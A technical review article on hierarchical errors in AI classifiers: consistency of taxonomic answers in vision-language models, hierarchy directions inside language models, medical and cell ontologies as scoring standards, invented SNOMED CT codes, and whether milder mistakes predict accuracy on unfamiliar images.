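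Their main score is the share of pictures for which every answer on the path is right:

$$\text{HCA}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{L_i}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_{ij}=y_{ij}\big]$$

Here $L_i$ is the number of levels for picture $i$, and $y_{ij}$ and $\hat y_{ij}$ are the correct answer and the model's answer at level $j$. One wrong answer makes the product zero. These are the results for plants, which have six levels from phylum to species. The last column is the middle column divided by the first.

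| Model | Species right | Whole path right | Whole path right when the species is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.6% | 17.7% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 55.0% | 32.8% | 60% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 42.6% | 19.2% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 63.0% | 35.5% | 56% |
| BioCLIP 2 | 95.3% | 37.9% | 40% |

Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open-weight model with 72 billion parameters, made at least one mistake on 67% of the plant paths and 64% of the animal paths. Much of this is ordinary misidentification. The model got the species wrong for 45% of the plants, which is enough to fail the path. For another 22%, it named the species correctly but put it in the wrong genus, family or broader group.

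Averaged over the six levels, the same model was right 80% of the time. If its answers at different levels were independent, it would get the whole path right for at most $0.80^6$, or about 27%, of the plants. The actual figure is 33%, so its answers are only slightly more consistent across levels than independent answers would be.

The score requires answers to be correct as well as consistent. A model that calls an oak a rose and then correctly says that roses are flowers is consistent, but it scores zero. The questions can't detect this kind of consistency either, because Tan and colleagues chose the incorrect answer options separately at each level. If a model picks the wrong species, the next question may not include that species' genus as an option.

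The score of BioCLIP 2, a specialist model that matches pictures to biological names, depends heavily on how the questions are put. It chose the right species for 95% of the plants, but when it matched the same pictures to the names of broader groups, it got every level of the classification right only 38% of the time. Looking up the broader groups from its species answers would raise that to 95%.

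### Is the language model to blame?

Most vision-language models have three parts. An encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, a projector converts these into a form that a language model can take in, and the language model writes the answer. Tan and colleagues argue that in open-weight models the last part is the bottleneck. They reach this by elimination:

1. **The wording.** Rephrasing the questions, asking for step-by-step reasoning and even including a complete bird taxonomy in the prompt made little difference.
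2. **The picture.** The researchers trained simple classifiers, known as linear probes, on the numbers inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The probes beat the model itself on both species and whole paths, and did about equally well on numbers from the encoder, the projector and the last layer. The relevant information had not got lost on the way.
3. **The language model on its own.** They replaced each picture with the name of the species and asked the same questions in text. The language model inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B got the whole path right for 64% of the plants and 52% of the animals, although it had been told the species.
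4. **The visual training.** The original language models, from before anyone connected them to an encoder, did no better on the whole, so learning to handle pictures had not damaged their knowledge.

Vision-language models also tended to do worst with pictures on the taxonomies where their language models did worst with text. The correlation was between 0.86 and 0.91 for the four open-weight models, though each figure is based on only a few taxonomies.

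The text results show a weakness but explain only part of the failure. The 7B model completed 64% of the plant paths when told the species, but only 42% when it had recognised the species from a picture, so something else goes wrong between seeing a plant and classifying it. That must be most of the problem in GPT-4o, which completed about 97% of the plant paths from the name but only 56% of those where it had recognised the species from a picture. Tan and colleagues accept that their explanation probably doesn't fit GPT-4o.

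The open-weight models may still contain the knowledge. When the researchers trained probes on the language model's internal representations of a species name alone, the probes recovered nearly every taxonomic path from the deeper layers. Tan and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the hierarchy but can't express it. However, the probes learned from labelled examples of the taxonomy, so their success shows only that the representations of different orders and families are easy to separate. A model could keep them separate without ever using the difference.

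Some of the failures may be due to flawed questions. GPT-4o was nearly perfect on plants when given their names, but it completed only 42% of the paths for man-made objects. It seems unlikely that the model knows the family of a rare herb but not what kind of thing a computer is. *Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning* (Li, Zheng and Ling, 2026) leaves these objects out of its tests for this reason. One question offers "machine", "electronic device" and "electronic equipment" as answers for a desktop computer but accepts only "machine".

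### Training a model to agree with itself

Tan and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on their plant questions, which raised the share of complete paths from 18% to 29%. They suspected that only changes to the language model's original training could fix the problem. Li and colleagues soon got much better results with the same model.

They first had the model list every level from the top down before answering. This raised the score on plants to 57.5% but cut the score on animals from about 20% to 4%. The model had been trained only on plants, so it began every list with the plant kingdom, even for pictures of animals.

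In a second experiment, a model wrote out the full classification of each plant. Among pictures where it got the species right, 79% of the classifications were correct when it had only the picture, and 99.5% were correct when the prompt also included the species name. The final method, VL-Taxon, therefore works in two stages. The model first reasons down the taxonomy to name the species, and then, given that name, answers the question about genus, family or order.

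The researchers trained it on ten pictures each of 3,771 plant species. For half of the species, the model imitated worked answers. For the other half, it learned by reinforcement, earning a reward for correct answers in the right format. These are the results before and after:

| | Species right | Whole path right | Whole path right when the species is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 42% → 74% | 18% → 63% | 44% → 85% |
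| Animals | 41% → 61% | 19% → 44% | 48% → 72% |
| Birds | 66% → 71% | 44% → 61% | 66% → 86% |

The last column matters most because it shows that the gain doesn't come only from recognising more species. The training covered 88% of the species in the plant test, so learning facts explains part of that result. It can't explain the animal result, because the model saw no animals in this training.

Without the first stage, the trained model completed 50% of the plant paths instead of 63%. Without the written reasoning it still completed 58%, so having the name in view helped more than reasoning step by step. The method makes a model consistent by having it identify the plant and then look up its family, as a person with a field guide would. If the model misidentified the plant, its answers would still be consistent, but the family would be wrong. The improvement is therefore little evidence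 that the model represents a spruce as a kind of conifer.

### Which wrong names do models give?

Neither study examined the wrong answers, but Rayeed and colleagues did in the taxonomic part of their benchmark, Bio-VQA. They took 100,000 photographs, 10,000 from each of ten groups such as birds, insects and mosses, and asked 18 open-weight models to name each organism's phylum, class, order and so on in their own words. The table shows the models' average accuracy, the accuracy of BioCLIP 2, and the severity of the models' mistakes, measured as the number of levels from the right answer up to the lowest common ancestor (LCA) it shares with the model's answer.

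| Level asked about | Average accuracy | BioCLIP 2 | Severity, from best model to worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phylum | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.16–0.99 |
| Class | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.62–1.31 |
| Order | 0.54 | 0.82 | 1.05–2.02 |
| Family | 0.38 | 0.78 | 1.73–2.30 |
| Genus | 0.25 | 0.69 | 2.04–3.66 |
| Scientific name | 0.12 | 0.54 | 2.46–4.02 |

The best model reached only 0.27 on scientific names. Larger models did better, but mostly on broad groups. InternVL3 gained 19 points on class and 6.5 on scientific name when scaled from 8 to 38 billion parameters. BioCLIP 2 had an advantage because it had trained on the collection the pictures came from. Its answers are also guaranteed to be consistent, since the researchers used the taxonomy to look up the broader groups for its species answer.

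Severity rises down the table partly because a deeper answer can be wrong at more levels. For a scientific name, a severity of 2 means that the wrong species is in the right family, 3 that it is in the right order, and 5 that it shares only the phylum. On average, the better models' wrong names therefore fell between the right family and the right order. A species drawn at random from the ten groups would usually be in another class and score 5 or more. Even the worst model did better than that, so the models' wrong answers do tend to be relatives of the correct species.

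In the phylum row, naming the wrong phylum gives a severity of at least 1, so an average below 1 means that some of the answers marked wrong scored zero. An answer marked wrong scores zero only if it lies inside the right phylum or is another name for it, as when a model says "Amphibia" for a frog when the answer should be "Chordata". Llama-3.2-Vision was wrong about the phylum 45% of the time with an average severity of 0.16, so at least 84% of the wrong answers that counted towards this average must have scored zero. Some of the model's apparent errors about the hierarchy are therefore errors about which groups biologists call phyla.

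Biologists also rename species. The green treefrog was *Hyla cinerea* until 2016 and is now *Dryophytes cinereus*, and a model that learned from older books will give the old name. Accepting synonyms raised the best model's overall accuracy only from 0.50 to 0.52, so outdated names explain few of its errors. The same model's average Wu-Palmer similarity was 0.72 and its average Lin similarity was 0.70. Both measures ranked the 18 models in almost the same order as plain accuracy, so they add little when comparing models.

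Severity ranked the models differently. Qwen2.5-VL-3B had the lowest overall severity, 2.22, with an accuracy of only 0.35. Its average was lowered by mistakes about phylum, which it got wrong more than half the time and where mistakes can only be small. But its mistakes about order and family were also the mildest of any model's, and that comparison is fair. The averages leave out replies that name no taxon, such as "a small brown bird". These made up between 2.5% and 23% of a model's answers and were more common among the less accurate models, so the averages make weaker models look better by excluding some of their vaguest failures.

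### The wrong options decide which mistakes are possible

Rayeed and colleagues also asked the models for each organism's common name twice, once as an open question and once with four options. Average accuracy was 4% on the open question and 65% with options, where guessing would give 25%. The models evidently recognised many names that they didn't produce unprompted. But multiple choice also limits each mistake to one of three wrong options, which changes what we can infer from it.

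The average severity of a model's mistakes depends on which wrong options it is offered. If a picture shows an oak and the other options are palm, rose and tulip, no mistake can have a height above 2 in the small taxonomy used earlier, even if the model would otherwise have called the oak a shark. If the other options are shark, trout and cat, every mistake has a height of 3, even if the model normally confuses plants only with other plants.

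In Bio-VQA, the wrong options for common names always came from the same class as the right answer, so a bird could only be mistaken for another bird. The severity of these mistakes ranged only from 3.02 to 3.40 across the 18 models, though the models differed widely in accuracy. On open questions about the same names, severity ranged from 2.71 to 4.18.

For each picture, Tan and colleagues instead used the three wrong labels that SigLIP, another model trained on images with text, ranked as the best matches. These options are confusing for SigLIP in particular, and when tested on them, it got 13% of the animal species right, below the 25% expected from guessing. It could succeed only where it ranked the right name above every wrong name in the taxonomy. Other models may confuse different species, and those confusions couldn't appear in the results unless SigLIP shared them.

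With random options, some models named up to 90% of species correctly, but the share of paths that were correct at every level stayed more than 20 points lower. Difficult options therefore don't fully explain the inconsistency between levels. Random options are also better for studying confusions, if there are enough questions. An analyst can divide the number of times a model chose palm for an oak by the number of times palm was an option, which gives a rate that doesn't depend on how often each option appeared. Only open questions can reveal mistakes that aren't among the options.

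### A hierarchy inside the model

The probes in *The LLM Bottleneck* suggested that a model can contain a hierarchy even when its answers are inconsistent. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) went further by changing the internal numbers and observing the effect on the answers. They studied four language models and five kinds of hierarchy: places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics.

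Their method starts from a phrase such as "Tokyo is part of". It takes the list of numbers $s$ that represents Tokyo in an earlier layer of the model and approximates how the model turns it into its representation of Japan in a later layer:

$$R(s)=Ws+b$$

The researchers estimated $W$ and $b$ from many child-parent pairs. Inverting the formula gives each parent a direction, such as one that represents being part of Japan. To read a concept's parent from the model, they checked which parent's direction best fit the concept's numbers. To steer the model, they subtracted the old parent's direction, added a new parent's, and checked whether the model then assigned the new parent a higher probability.

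They estimated the formula on some branches of each hierarchy and tested it on others. For example, they estimated it on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, then tested it on Asia and Africa. In Llama 3.1 8B, they identified the right parent 75% of the time. Accuracy ranged from 74% to 84% across the four models, and fell below 2% when they shuffled the parents' names within each level. Steering Llama worked 56% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random changes of the same size. These controls make it very likely that the directions carry information about which concepts belong to which parents.

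The standard for successful steering is fairly lenient, though, because the new parent only had to overtake the old one. It became the model's top choice in 31% of cases. The researchers also kept only pairs that the model had already answered correctly in a multiple-choice test, so their results describe how models represent relations they can identify, without measuring how many they can identify.

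### How the two can coexist

A model can contain information that has little influence on its answers. Sakata and colleagues found directions in Qwen3 14B that identified the correct parents of organisms in the hierarchy 80% of the time, but steering with those directions worked only 12% of the time. Perhaps the model relies on other directions that the method missed. A probe can't show which directions the model uses, because it only has to find the information somewhere in the model.

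Different levels of the hierarchy may also depend on partly separate information. Using one formula for all levels and subjects lowered steering success in Llama from 56% to 36%, while separate formulas for each subject and level worked best. If the model used the same operation to move up each level, one formula should have worked about as well. Knowing that a spruce is a conifer and that a conifer is a plant may be more like knowing two separate facts than applying one rule twice.

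The clearest sign of this comes from an experiment in which the researchers edited only a place's direct parent and then asked about the levels above it. When they moved the city of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, the model correctly favoured Northern Africa over Western Asia, and Africa over Asia. Over all such edits to places in Llama, however, the continent changed in 63% of cases and the country in only 30%. In at least 33% of cases, then, the continent changed but the country didn't, so the new continent can't have followed from the country.

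Even the hierarchy that the researchers read from the model was inconsistent in places. For a dolphin, the best-fitting parent was correctly Cetacea, the group of whales and dolphins, but the best fit one level up was fish. For Leping, a city in China, the best-fitting country was India and the best-fitting region was Eastern Asia. A model's hierarchy can be mostly right at every level and still give a contradictory path, because an error at any one level makes the path wrong.

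The model also answers each question separately, so its answer about the taxonomic order need not agree with its earlier answer about the species. VL-Taxon became more consistent when the next question included the species name, which fits this explanation. Inconsistent answers are therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a hierarchy. Detecting a hierarchy with a probe is also weak evidence that the model uses it.

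A model's confusions may not match how it classifies things when asked. For example, a model that mistakes one spruce for another may still put both in the wrong family, and one that names the family correctly may mistake a spruce for a fern.

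## Medical and biological knowledge graphs as the standard

Specialists in medicine and biology have built large classifications for their own work, so researchers who study models in these fields rarely need to create a taxonomy. But which concepts are close together in a classification depends on the purpose it was built for.

Hospitals use codes from the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD) to justify costs to insurers, and health agencies use them to compile statistics on disease. In the ninth revision, ICD-9, the digits of a code show its place in the hierarchy. Atrial fibrillation (427.31) belongs to cardiac dysrhythmias (427), which belong to diseases of the circulatory system (390–459). Some diseases could reasonably go in more than one group. ICD-9 puts streptococcal tonsillitis with infectious diseases, but other acute tonsillitis with diseases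 of the respiratory system.

SNOMED CT is a much larger vocabulary for recording clinical detail in health records, covering procedures, findings and parts of the body as well as diseases. An ICD coder lists codes for a whole hospital stay, whereas a SNOMED CT code usually belongs to a particular phrase in the text. Its code numbers don't encode the hierarchy. For example, "creatinine measurement" is 70901006, and "creatinine measurement, serum" is 113075003.

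The Cell Ontology gives laboratories a shared set of names for cell types, which they would otherwise label inconsistently. Wang, Pisco and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging the Cell Ontology to classify unseen cell types*, counted 2,331 types in it, joined by "is a" links. Two types can be neighbours because they share a single property. In an example from *PuMA* by Bickmann, Sandmann and colleagues (2025), platelets, which help blood to clot, are siblings of corneocytes, the dead cells on the skin's surface, because neither has a nucleus.

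### Codes that appear on the same record

Boggust and colleagues used ICD-9 to audit MIMIC-III, a collection of real hospital records that many researchers use to train medical coding models. Abstraction alignment normally adds up a model's probabilities along a graph, but this audit involved no model. For each note, the researchers set each concept's value to the number of codes under that concept that human coders had assigned. They did this for 3,372 notes, using a seven-level graph of 21,116 codes and groups.

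Four coding experts then explored the results. Two were hospital coders with decades of experience, and two oversaw the use of ICD at national health organisations. One coder found the mix of codes realistic, since a single visit might produce twenty diagnoses, two procedures and perhaps one supplementary code. Another noticed many codes for heart and hormonal diseases but very few for pregnancy and childbirth. That makes sense for a large hospital, but a model trained on these records would get few examples of the codes a maternity clinic needs.

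The imbalance would also affect a study of the model's confusions. If the model predicted circulatory diseases whenever it was unsure, its mistakes on circulatory patients would stay within the right group. The mistakes of the classifier that overpredicted fish appeared to follow its taxonomy for the same reason.

The experts were most concerned about vague codes. ICD-9 often has an "other" or "unspecified" code alongside the specific ones, and "other metabolic and immunity disorders" frequently appeared on the same notes as "other and unspecified anemias". The coders said that good coding often means asking the doctor for more detail, partly because insurers are more likely to pay for a specific diagnosis. A model trained on these notes might learn to assign an unspecified code when a better one exists. The WHO made many codes more specific in the tenth revision, which supports the experts'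 concern.

The group names make the problem look worse than it is, though, because they are vaguer than some of the diagnoses they cover. "Other metabolic and immunity disorders" covers codes 270–279, which include gout and obesity, and "other and unspecified anemias" includes anaemia from sudden blood loss. A count of the individual unspecified codes would be better evidence of overuse.

The audit also used concept co-confusion, which normally measures how often a model divides its probability between two concepts. Here it measured how often two kinds of code appeared on the same note. The experts often saw hormonal and metabolic diseases together with high blood pressure, and one explained that "patients with diabetes end up with hypertension". This is not a confusion, because both codes can be correct when a patient has both conditions.

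Common codes will also appear together by chance. If one code is on 50% of notes and another is on 40%, we would expect both on 20% of notes even if the conditions were unrelated. To find real confusions, researchers could have two people code the same notes and look for places where one used a different code from the other. But if one coder writes "diabetes, anaemia" and the other writes "diabetes, gout, obesity", we can't tell whether gout or obesity replaced anaemia.

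The audit does help answer the earlier question of whether the researchers rescaled the two values in the co-confusion formula to add up to one. When a note has one code under each of two concepts, both values are 1, so the printed formula gives a score of 0 and the rescaled version gives 1. Only the rescaled version would pick out codes that appear together, so the researchers almost certainly used it.

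### Distance between cell types

Many single-cell models predict a cell's type from measurements of its gene activity. Researchers can score a wrong prediction by its path length from the true type in the Cell Ontology, so a parent or child of the true type scores 1 and a sibling scores 2. Bickmann and colleagues used this rule to test a database that suggests cell types from the genes mentioned alongside them in research articles.

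In *Learning Biological Hierarchies in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Guo and Henao (2026) checked whether these distances correspond to differences in gene activity. They took 173 human cell types from 28 organs, summarised each type's average gene activity in 50 numbers, and compared every pair. On their scale, 0 means the same pattern of activity and 1 means unrelated patterns.

| Links apart in the Cell Ontology | Average difference in gene activity | Standard deviation |
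|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 1.06 | 0.12 |

The average difference in gene activity rises with each link up to ten, then levels off. About 70% of the rise comes between one and four links. If mistakes are scored by the number of links, one ten links away counts as twice as bad as one five links away, although the average difference is only about 10% greater. Deselaers and Ferrari found a similar pattern in cropped photographs, where all distantly related categories looked about equally different.

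Guo and Henao report a correlation of 0.91 between the two kinds of distance, but they calculated it from ten averages. It doesn't show how much individual pairs vary, especially close relatives, which have the largest standard deviation. Across individual pairs in nine other datasets, the correlation was 0.41, ranging from 0.31 in kidney to 0.58 in blood. Wang and colleagues had found stronger correlations, 0.65 in lung and 0.93 in pancreas, where Guo and Henao found 0.51 and 0.38. The two studies used different data. Wang and colleagues also measured closeness by random walks through the ontology instead of counting links, so a result for one measure may not hold for the other.

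A score could mislead where distance in the ontology doesn't match similarity in gene activity. Two kinds of cytotoxic (cell-killing) T cell, CD4-positive and CD8-positive, are far apart in the ontology but have similar gene activity. A model that confuses them would score poorly for an understandable mistake. Broad terms such as "connective tissue cell" have the opposite problem. They are one link from many of their subtypes, but their average gene activity is far from any subtype's.

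Another measure compares the distances between cell types inside a model with their distances in the ontology, and doesn't need wrong predictions. Guo and Henao adapted it from *Biology-driven insights into the power of single-cell foundation models*, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Ye and colleagues. Guo and Henao's model, scOntoFM, tied with an earlier one, SCimilarity, at 0.796 on a standard test of how well cells group by type and how well data from different sources mix. scOntoFM did much better on the ontology measure in most tissues.

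This difference is less impressive because Guo and Henao trained scOntoFM to reproduce the same ontology distances. In *Cell-ontology guided transcriptome foundation model*, Yuan, Zhan and colleagues (2024) also trained a model to match relations in the Cell Ontology. High ontology scores for such models show that the training worked, but they are not evidence that a model would discover the hierarchy from gene activity alone.

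### Invented codes and near misses

In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) had three language models assign SNOMED CT codes to phrases in hospital discharge summaries. Newer models have since replaced all three. In one test, the researchers marked the phrases in advance, so the models only had to supply the codes. We can work out how their answers divided from the reported accuracies:

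| Model | Right | Real code, but wrong | Invented code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 56% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 41% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 42% | 19% |

Only the wrong answers in the middle column can be near misses. An invented code matches no concept in SNOMED CT, so it has no distance from the right answer. Leaving these answers out of the average distance could make a model look better than it is if it invents codes for difficult concepts. Born and colleagues found that invented codes were slightly more common for specific concepts deep in the hierarchy (correlation 0.09).

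A model may interpret a phrase correctly and still give an invented code. Many of the phrases that most often led to invented codes were abbreviations for routine blood tests, such as MCV, the average volume of a red blood cell. GPT-5.2 sometimes answered MCV with 787-2, a correct code for that test in a different medical vocabulary, LOINC. It had evidently identified the concept but not followed the instruction to use SNOMED CT. In other cases, a model may have identified the concept but failed to produce its code.

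Software could easily catch most of the invented codes, because the last digit of a SNOMED CT code is a check digit calculated from the others, and the models usually got it wrong. According to the paper's conclusion, about a third of the nonexistent codes broke the formatting rules, but the paper's tables imply that at least 96% did in every test where the models had to recall codes from memory. In those tests, 3% to 5% of the distinct codes were real but retired, like the old species names that some models give for frogs.

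When a model gave a real but wrong code, Born and colleagues measured the path length between that code and the right one. Average distances were shortest when the researchers had marked the phrases in advance, perhaps because the exact phrase shows how specific the answer should be. They were longest for Amazon Comprehend Medical, a specialised system that tried to infer a specific disorder even when the phrase in the text was only "disease".

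For most systems, wrong answers were as likely to be too deep in the hierarchy as too shallow, and the median difference in depth was zero. That doesn't show that the answers were close to the correct ones, because two concepts at the same depth can be in different branches. The study shows the distances in a box plot but doesn't compare them with chance, so it can't establish that the models' mistakes follow the hierarchy.

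The answer key is also a problem. All seven researchers work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing system, and they used that system to relabel the test documents. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then removed 13% of the new labels as unsuitable, including some that were correct. The researchers acknowledge that the relabelling favours their product and say their main interest was invented codes.

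The change of answer key also affects the distances. For one blood result, the original key listed "creatinine measurement" and the new key lists "creatinine measurement, serum". The more general answer was correct under the original key but is a near miss under the new one. Some near misses may therefore reflect how detailed Emtelligent's system is rather than how a model organises medical concepts.

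Nearly all the invented codes disappeared when the models chose from a list of up to five concepts that a search had found for each phrase. Giving partial credit for answers similar in meaning then raised the models' scores from 12–15% to 41–45%. This suggests that many wrong answers were related to the right ones, but the search alone could have produced many of these apparent near misses, because it picked concepts whose names were numerically similar to the phrase and the partial-credit score used the same kind of similarity.

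### Wrong answers that replace nothing

Some systems read a passage and list every concept it expresses, even those it doesn't name. In *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts*, Liu, Nishida and colleagues (2026) used two older language models, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, to do this for biological processes. They then examined 104 answers from 20 passages that didn't match the official labels. In 18 cases the passage did support the answer, so the labels were incomplete. They sorted the other 86 by how the mistake arose:

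| Type of error | Number | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Context over-generalization | 31 | Took one part or result of a process as evidence for the whole process |
| Inferential overreach | 28 | Added causal steps that the passage doesn't support |
| Lexical triggering | 11 | Reacted to a keyword, such as answering "male gonad development" because the passage mentions a testis |
| Granularity mismatch | 11 | Chose the right branch of the hierarchy but an answer that was too general or too specific |
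| Semantic scope shift | 5 | Named a different kind of process, such as memory instead of learning |

Only granularity mismatches, 13% of the real errors, are near misses by definition. The other types describe faulty reasoning, and the wrong answers could be anywhere in the hierarchy. The Gene Ontology, which supplied the official labels for these passages, places learning and memory as siblings under "learning or memory", but Liu and colleagues describe the switch from learning to memory as a move to an entirely different branch. Their classification therefore treats this error as a change of subject, even though it is a mild mistake by path length.

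Many of these errors aren't confusions in the usual sense either, because the model adds a wrong answer without replacing a right one. For example, it might list "gene expression" in addition to all the right answers. An analyst could measure the distance from the wrong answer to the nearest right one, but that distance tends to be shorter for passages with many right answers.

Liu and colleagues measure closeness starting from the right answers instead. For each correct concept that was missing from the training data, they find the model's closest answer and calculate how much of the path down the hierarchy the two share. Adding more answers can never lower this score, so a model could improve it by listing more concepts. Reports of the score should therefore include how many answers the model gave.

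### When a near miss is dangerous

All of these distances measure how a classification arranges concepts, which can be very different from how much harm a mistake would do. In ICD-9, for example, potassium that is too high (276.7) and too low (276.8) have neighbouring codes under the same parent, but they need opposite treatment. Doctors give potassium to a patient who has too little, but giving it to a patient who already has too much can stop the heart.

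Compare that mistake with two others, using the standard ICD-9 hierarchy:

| Right answer | Given answer | Path length | Wu-Palmer similarity | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High potassium | Low potassium | 2 | 0.80 | Treatment that could kill the patient |
| Iron-deficiency anaemia from chronic blood loss | Anaemia, unspecified | 4 | 0.50 | A true but vague diagnosis, and perhaps more tests |
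| Streptococcal tonsillitis | Acute tonsillitis | 7 | 0.22 | A missed or delayed course of antibiotics |

The potassium mistake scores as the mildest on both measures, although it is the most dangerous of the three. The tonsillitis mistake scores as the worst because ICD-9 separates the two diagnoses near the top of the hierarchy. The anaemia example shows how catch-all codes distort distance. "Anaemia, unspecified" is a more general description of the patient's condition, but it has its own branch instead of being a parent of the specific anaemias.

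An invented code has no measurable distance from the correct code, but it may be safer in practice than a near miss. Software can reject a code with the wrong check digit, but a real code that is wrong for the case, such as the one for low potassium, would pass any test of whether the code exists.

A better way to measure harm is to ask clinicians how costly each confusion would be. If $p_u$ is how common condition $u$ is, $M_{uv}$ is how often the model answers $v$ for it, and $C_{uv}$ is the cost of that mistake, then

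$$\text{expected harm}=\sum_u p_u\sum_v M_{uv}\,C_{uv}$$

Suppose one model makes ten potassium mistakes, each with a harm score of 50, and another makes ten tonsillitis mistakes, each with a harm score of 1. The first model has the better severity, 2 against 7, but does 50 times as much harm. Harm can also depend on the direction of the mistake, while path length is the same in both directions. Calling a cancer benign may delay life-saving treatment, whereas calling a benign tumour cancerous may lead to unnecessary treatment.

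None of the medical studies above had clinicians rate the harm of individual confusions, so they don't show how often taxonomic distance doesn't match harm. Clinicians couldn't rate every pair of codes in ICD-9, but they could rate the pairs that a model confuses.

In a test of how a model organises concepts, mistaking high potassium for low potassium still counts as a near miss, because both are disorders of the same substance. But a language model might confuse the two because their ICD-9 names, "hyperpotassemia" and "hypopotassemia", are so similar. Researchers could check this by describing the conditions as "too much potassium in the blood" and "too little potassium in the blood" and seeing whether the model still confuses them.

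## What the pattern of errors predicts, and whether training can improve it

A model that mistakes an ostrich for a crane has probably picked up on its long legs and neck, which a drawing would also show. A model that mistakes it for a lion may have picked up on the grass, which a drawing could easily leave out. If this holds in general, models that make milder mistakes on familiar pictures should do better on unfamiliar ones, even when they are no more accurate on the familiar ones. Shi and colleagues tested this on 75 image models.

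### Predicting accuracy on unfamiliar pictures

The researchers measured the severity of each model's mistakes on the original ImageNet photographs, using the distance based on how many classes the lowest common ancestor (LCA) covers. They compared this with the model's accuracy on five other test sets. ImageNet-v2 contains new photographs similar to the originals. ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys and other renditions. ImageNet-A contains photographs that an ordinary image network got wrong, and ObjectNet shows everyday objects from odd angles and in odd places.

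Of the 75 models, 36 learned from ImageNet's class labels. The other 39, mostly versions of CLIP, learned from images with text. For each new test set, the table gives R², the share of the variation in accuracy that a straight-line prediction accounts for.

| Test set | All models: accuracy | All models: severity | Class labels: accuracy | Class labels: severity | Images with text: accuracy | Images with text: severity |
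|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-v2 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| ObjectNet | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Across all 75 models, ImageNet accuracy barely predicts accuracy on sketches, while severity predicts it well. Within the CLIP models or the conventional networks alone, however, ImageNet accuracy predicts it about as well as severity does. The large difference in the pooled results arises because CLIP models often do worse than conventional networks on ImageNet but better on sketches. The two groups fall on separate lines when sketch accuracy is plotted against ImageNet accuracy, but roughly on one line when it is plotted against severity.

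Severity adds little when comparing models trained on the same kind of data, because it nearly duplicates accuracy. On ImageNet, the two have a correlation of 0.99 among models trained on class labels and 0.97 among those trained on images with text. Severity is therefore mainly useful for comparing models that learned in different ways. When Shi and colleagues used it to predict accuracy on ObjectNet for all 75 models, the average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.18 when they used ImageNet accuracy. Among models trained on class labels alone, the error was 0.065 with severity and 0.068 with ImageNet accuracy.

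ImageNet-v2 is the exception in the pooled results. Shi and colleagues suggest that its photographs are so similar to ImageNet's that misleading cues, such as grass behind ostriches, still help models classify them correctly.

There is also a problem with comparing severity across the two groups. Rayeed and colleagues advise comparing it only between models of similar accuracy. In their test of 18 vision-language models, more accurate models tended to make milder mistakes, but the rank correlation was only −0.66. Shi and colleagues' models differ a lot in accuracy, as four of them show. The distance column here is severity multiplied by the error rate:

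| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Severity | Distance over all pictures | Accuracy on sketches | Accuracy on ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 6.64 | 2.01 | 20.2% | 27.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 73.3% | 6.54 | 1.75 | 23.5% | 31.6% |
| CLIP RN50 | 57.9% | 6.33 | 2.66 | 33.2% | 39.8% |
| CLIP RN50x4 | 64.1% | 6.17 | 2.21 | 41.5% | 50.4% |

The CLIP models have lower severity, but they make more mistakes, so their distance over all pictures is greater. CLIP was not trained on ImageNet's list of classes, so it could easily have trouble with fine distinctions such as those between dog breeds. Its lower severity may partly reflect extra mild mistakes of this kind rather than better features. Counting the errors at each level of the hierarchy would help separate the two explanations.

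### Hierarchies built by machine

Shi and colleagues also built 75 hierarchies without WordNet, one from each model. They averaged the model's internal features for each class and divided the classes into 2 clusters, then 4, and so on up to 512. The distance between two classes depended on the finest division that kept them together. They made each division independently, so two classes could be together in a fine division but apart in a coarser one, which can't happen in a real taxonomy.

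Severity measured on the machine-built hierarchies still predicted accuracy on unfamiliar pictures. The correlation averaged 0.93 on ObjectNet and 0.66 on ImageNet-A, compared with 0.96 and 0.84 with WordNet. WordNet also beat the best of the 75 machine-built hierarchies on all four of the harder test sets. This suggests that a human taxonomy captures something useful that clusters of a model's features miss. The study has no results for a shuffled WordNet, which would show how much of the correlation depends on the taxonomy's content.

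### Why the correlation doesn't show a cause

The researchers think this happens because related classes share features that remain reliable in new settings, while misleading cues tend to link unrelated classes. For example, ostriches and cranes have long legs in any setting, but ostriches and lions both appear on grass only in certain photographs. A model that relies on reliable features should therefore make milder mistakes and cope better with new pictures.

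They illustrated this with simulated data for four classes in two pairs. One feature had average values of 1 and 3 for the classes in one pair and 15 and 17 for those in the other, so it followed the hierarchy. Another had averages of 1 and 17 in one pair and 7 and 21 in the other, so it cut across the hierarchy. One model used only the hierarchical feature and the other only the cross-cutting one, and both also received random noise. The researchers then removed the cross-cutting feature from the new data:

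| Feature the model used | Errors on familiar data | Severity | Errors on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the hierarchy | 33% | 1.0 | 32% |
| Cuts across the hierarchy | 14% | 2.0 | 75% |

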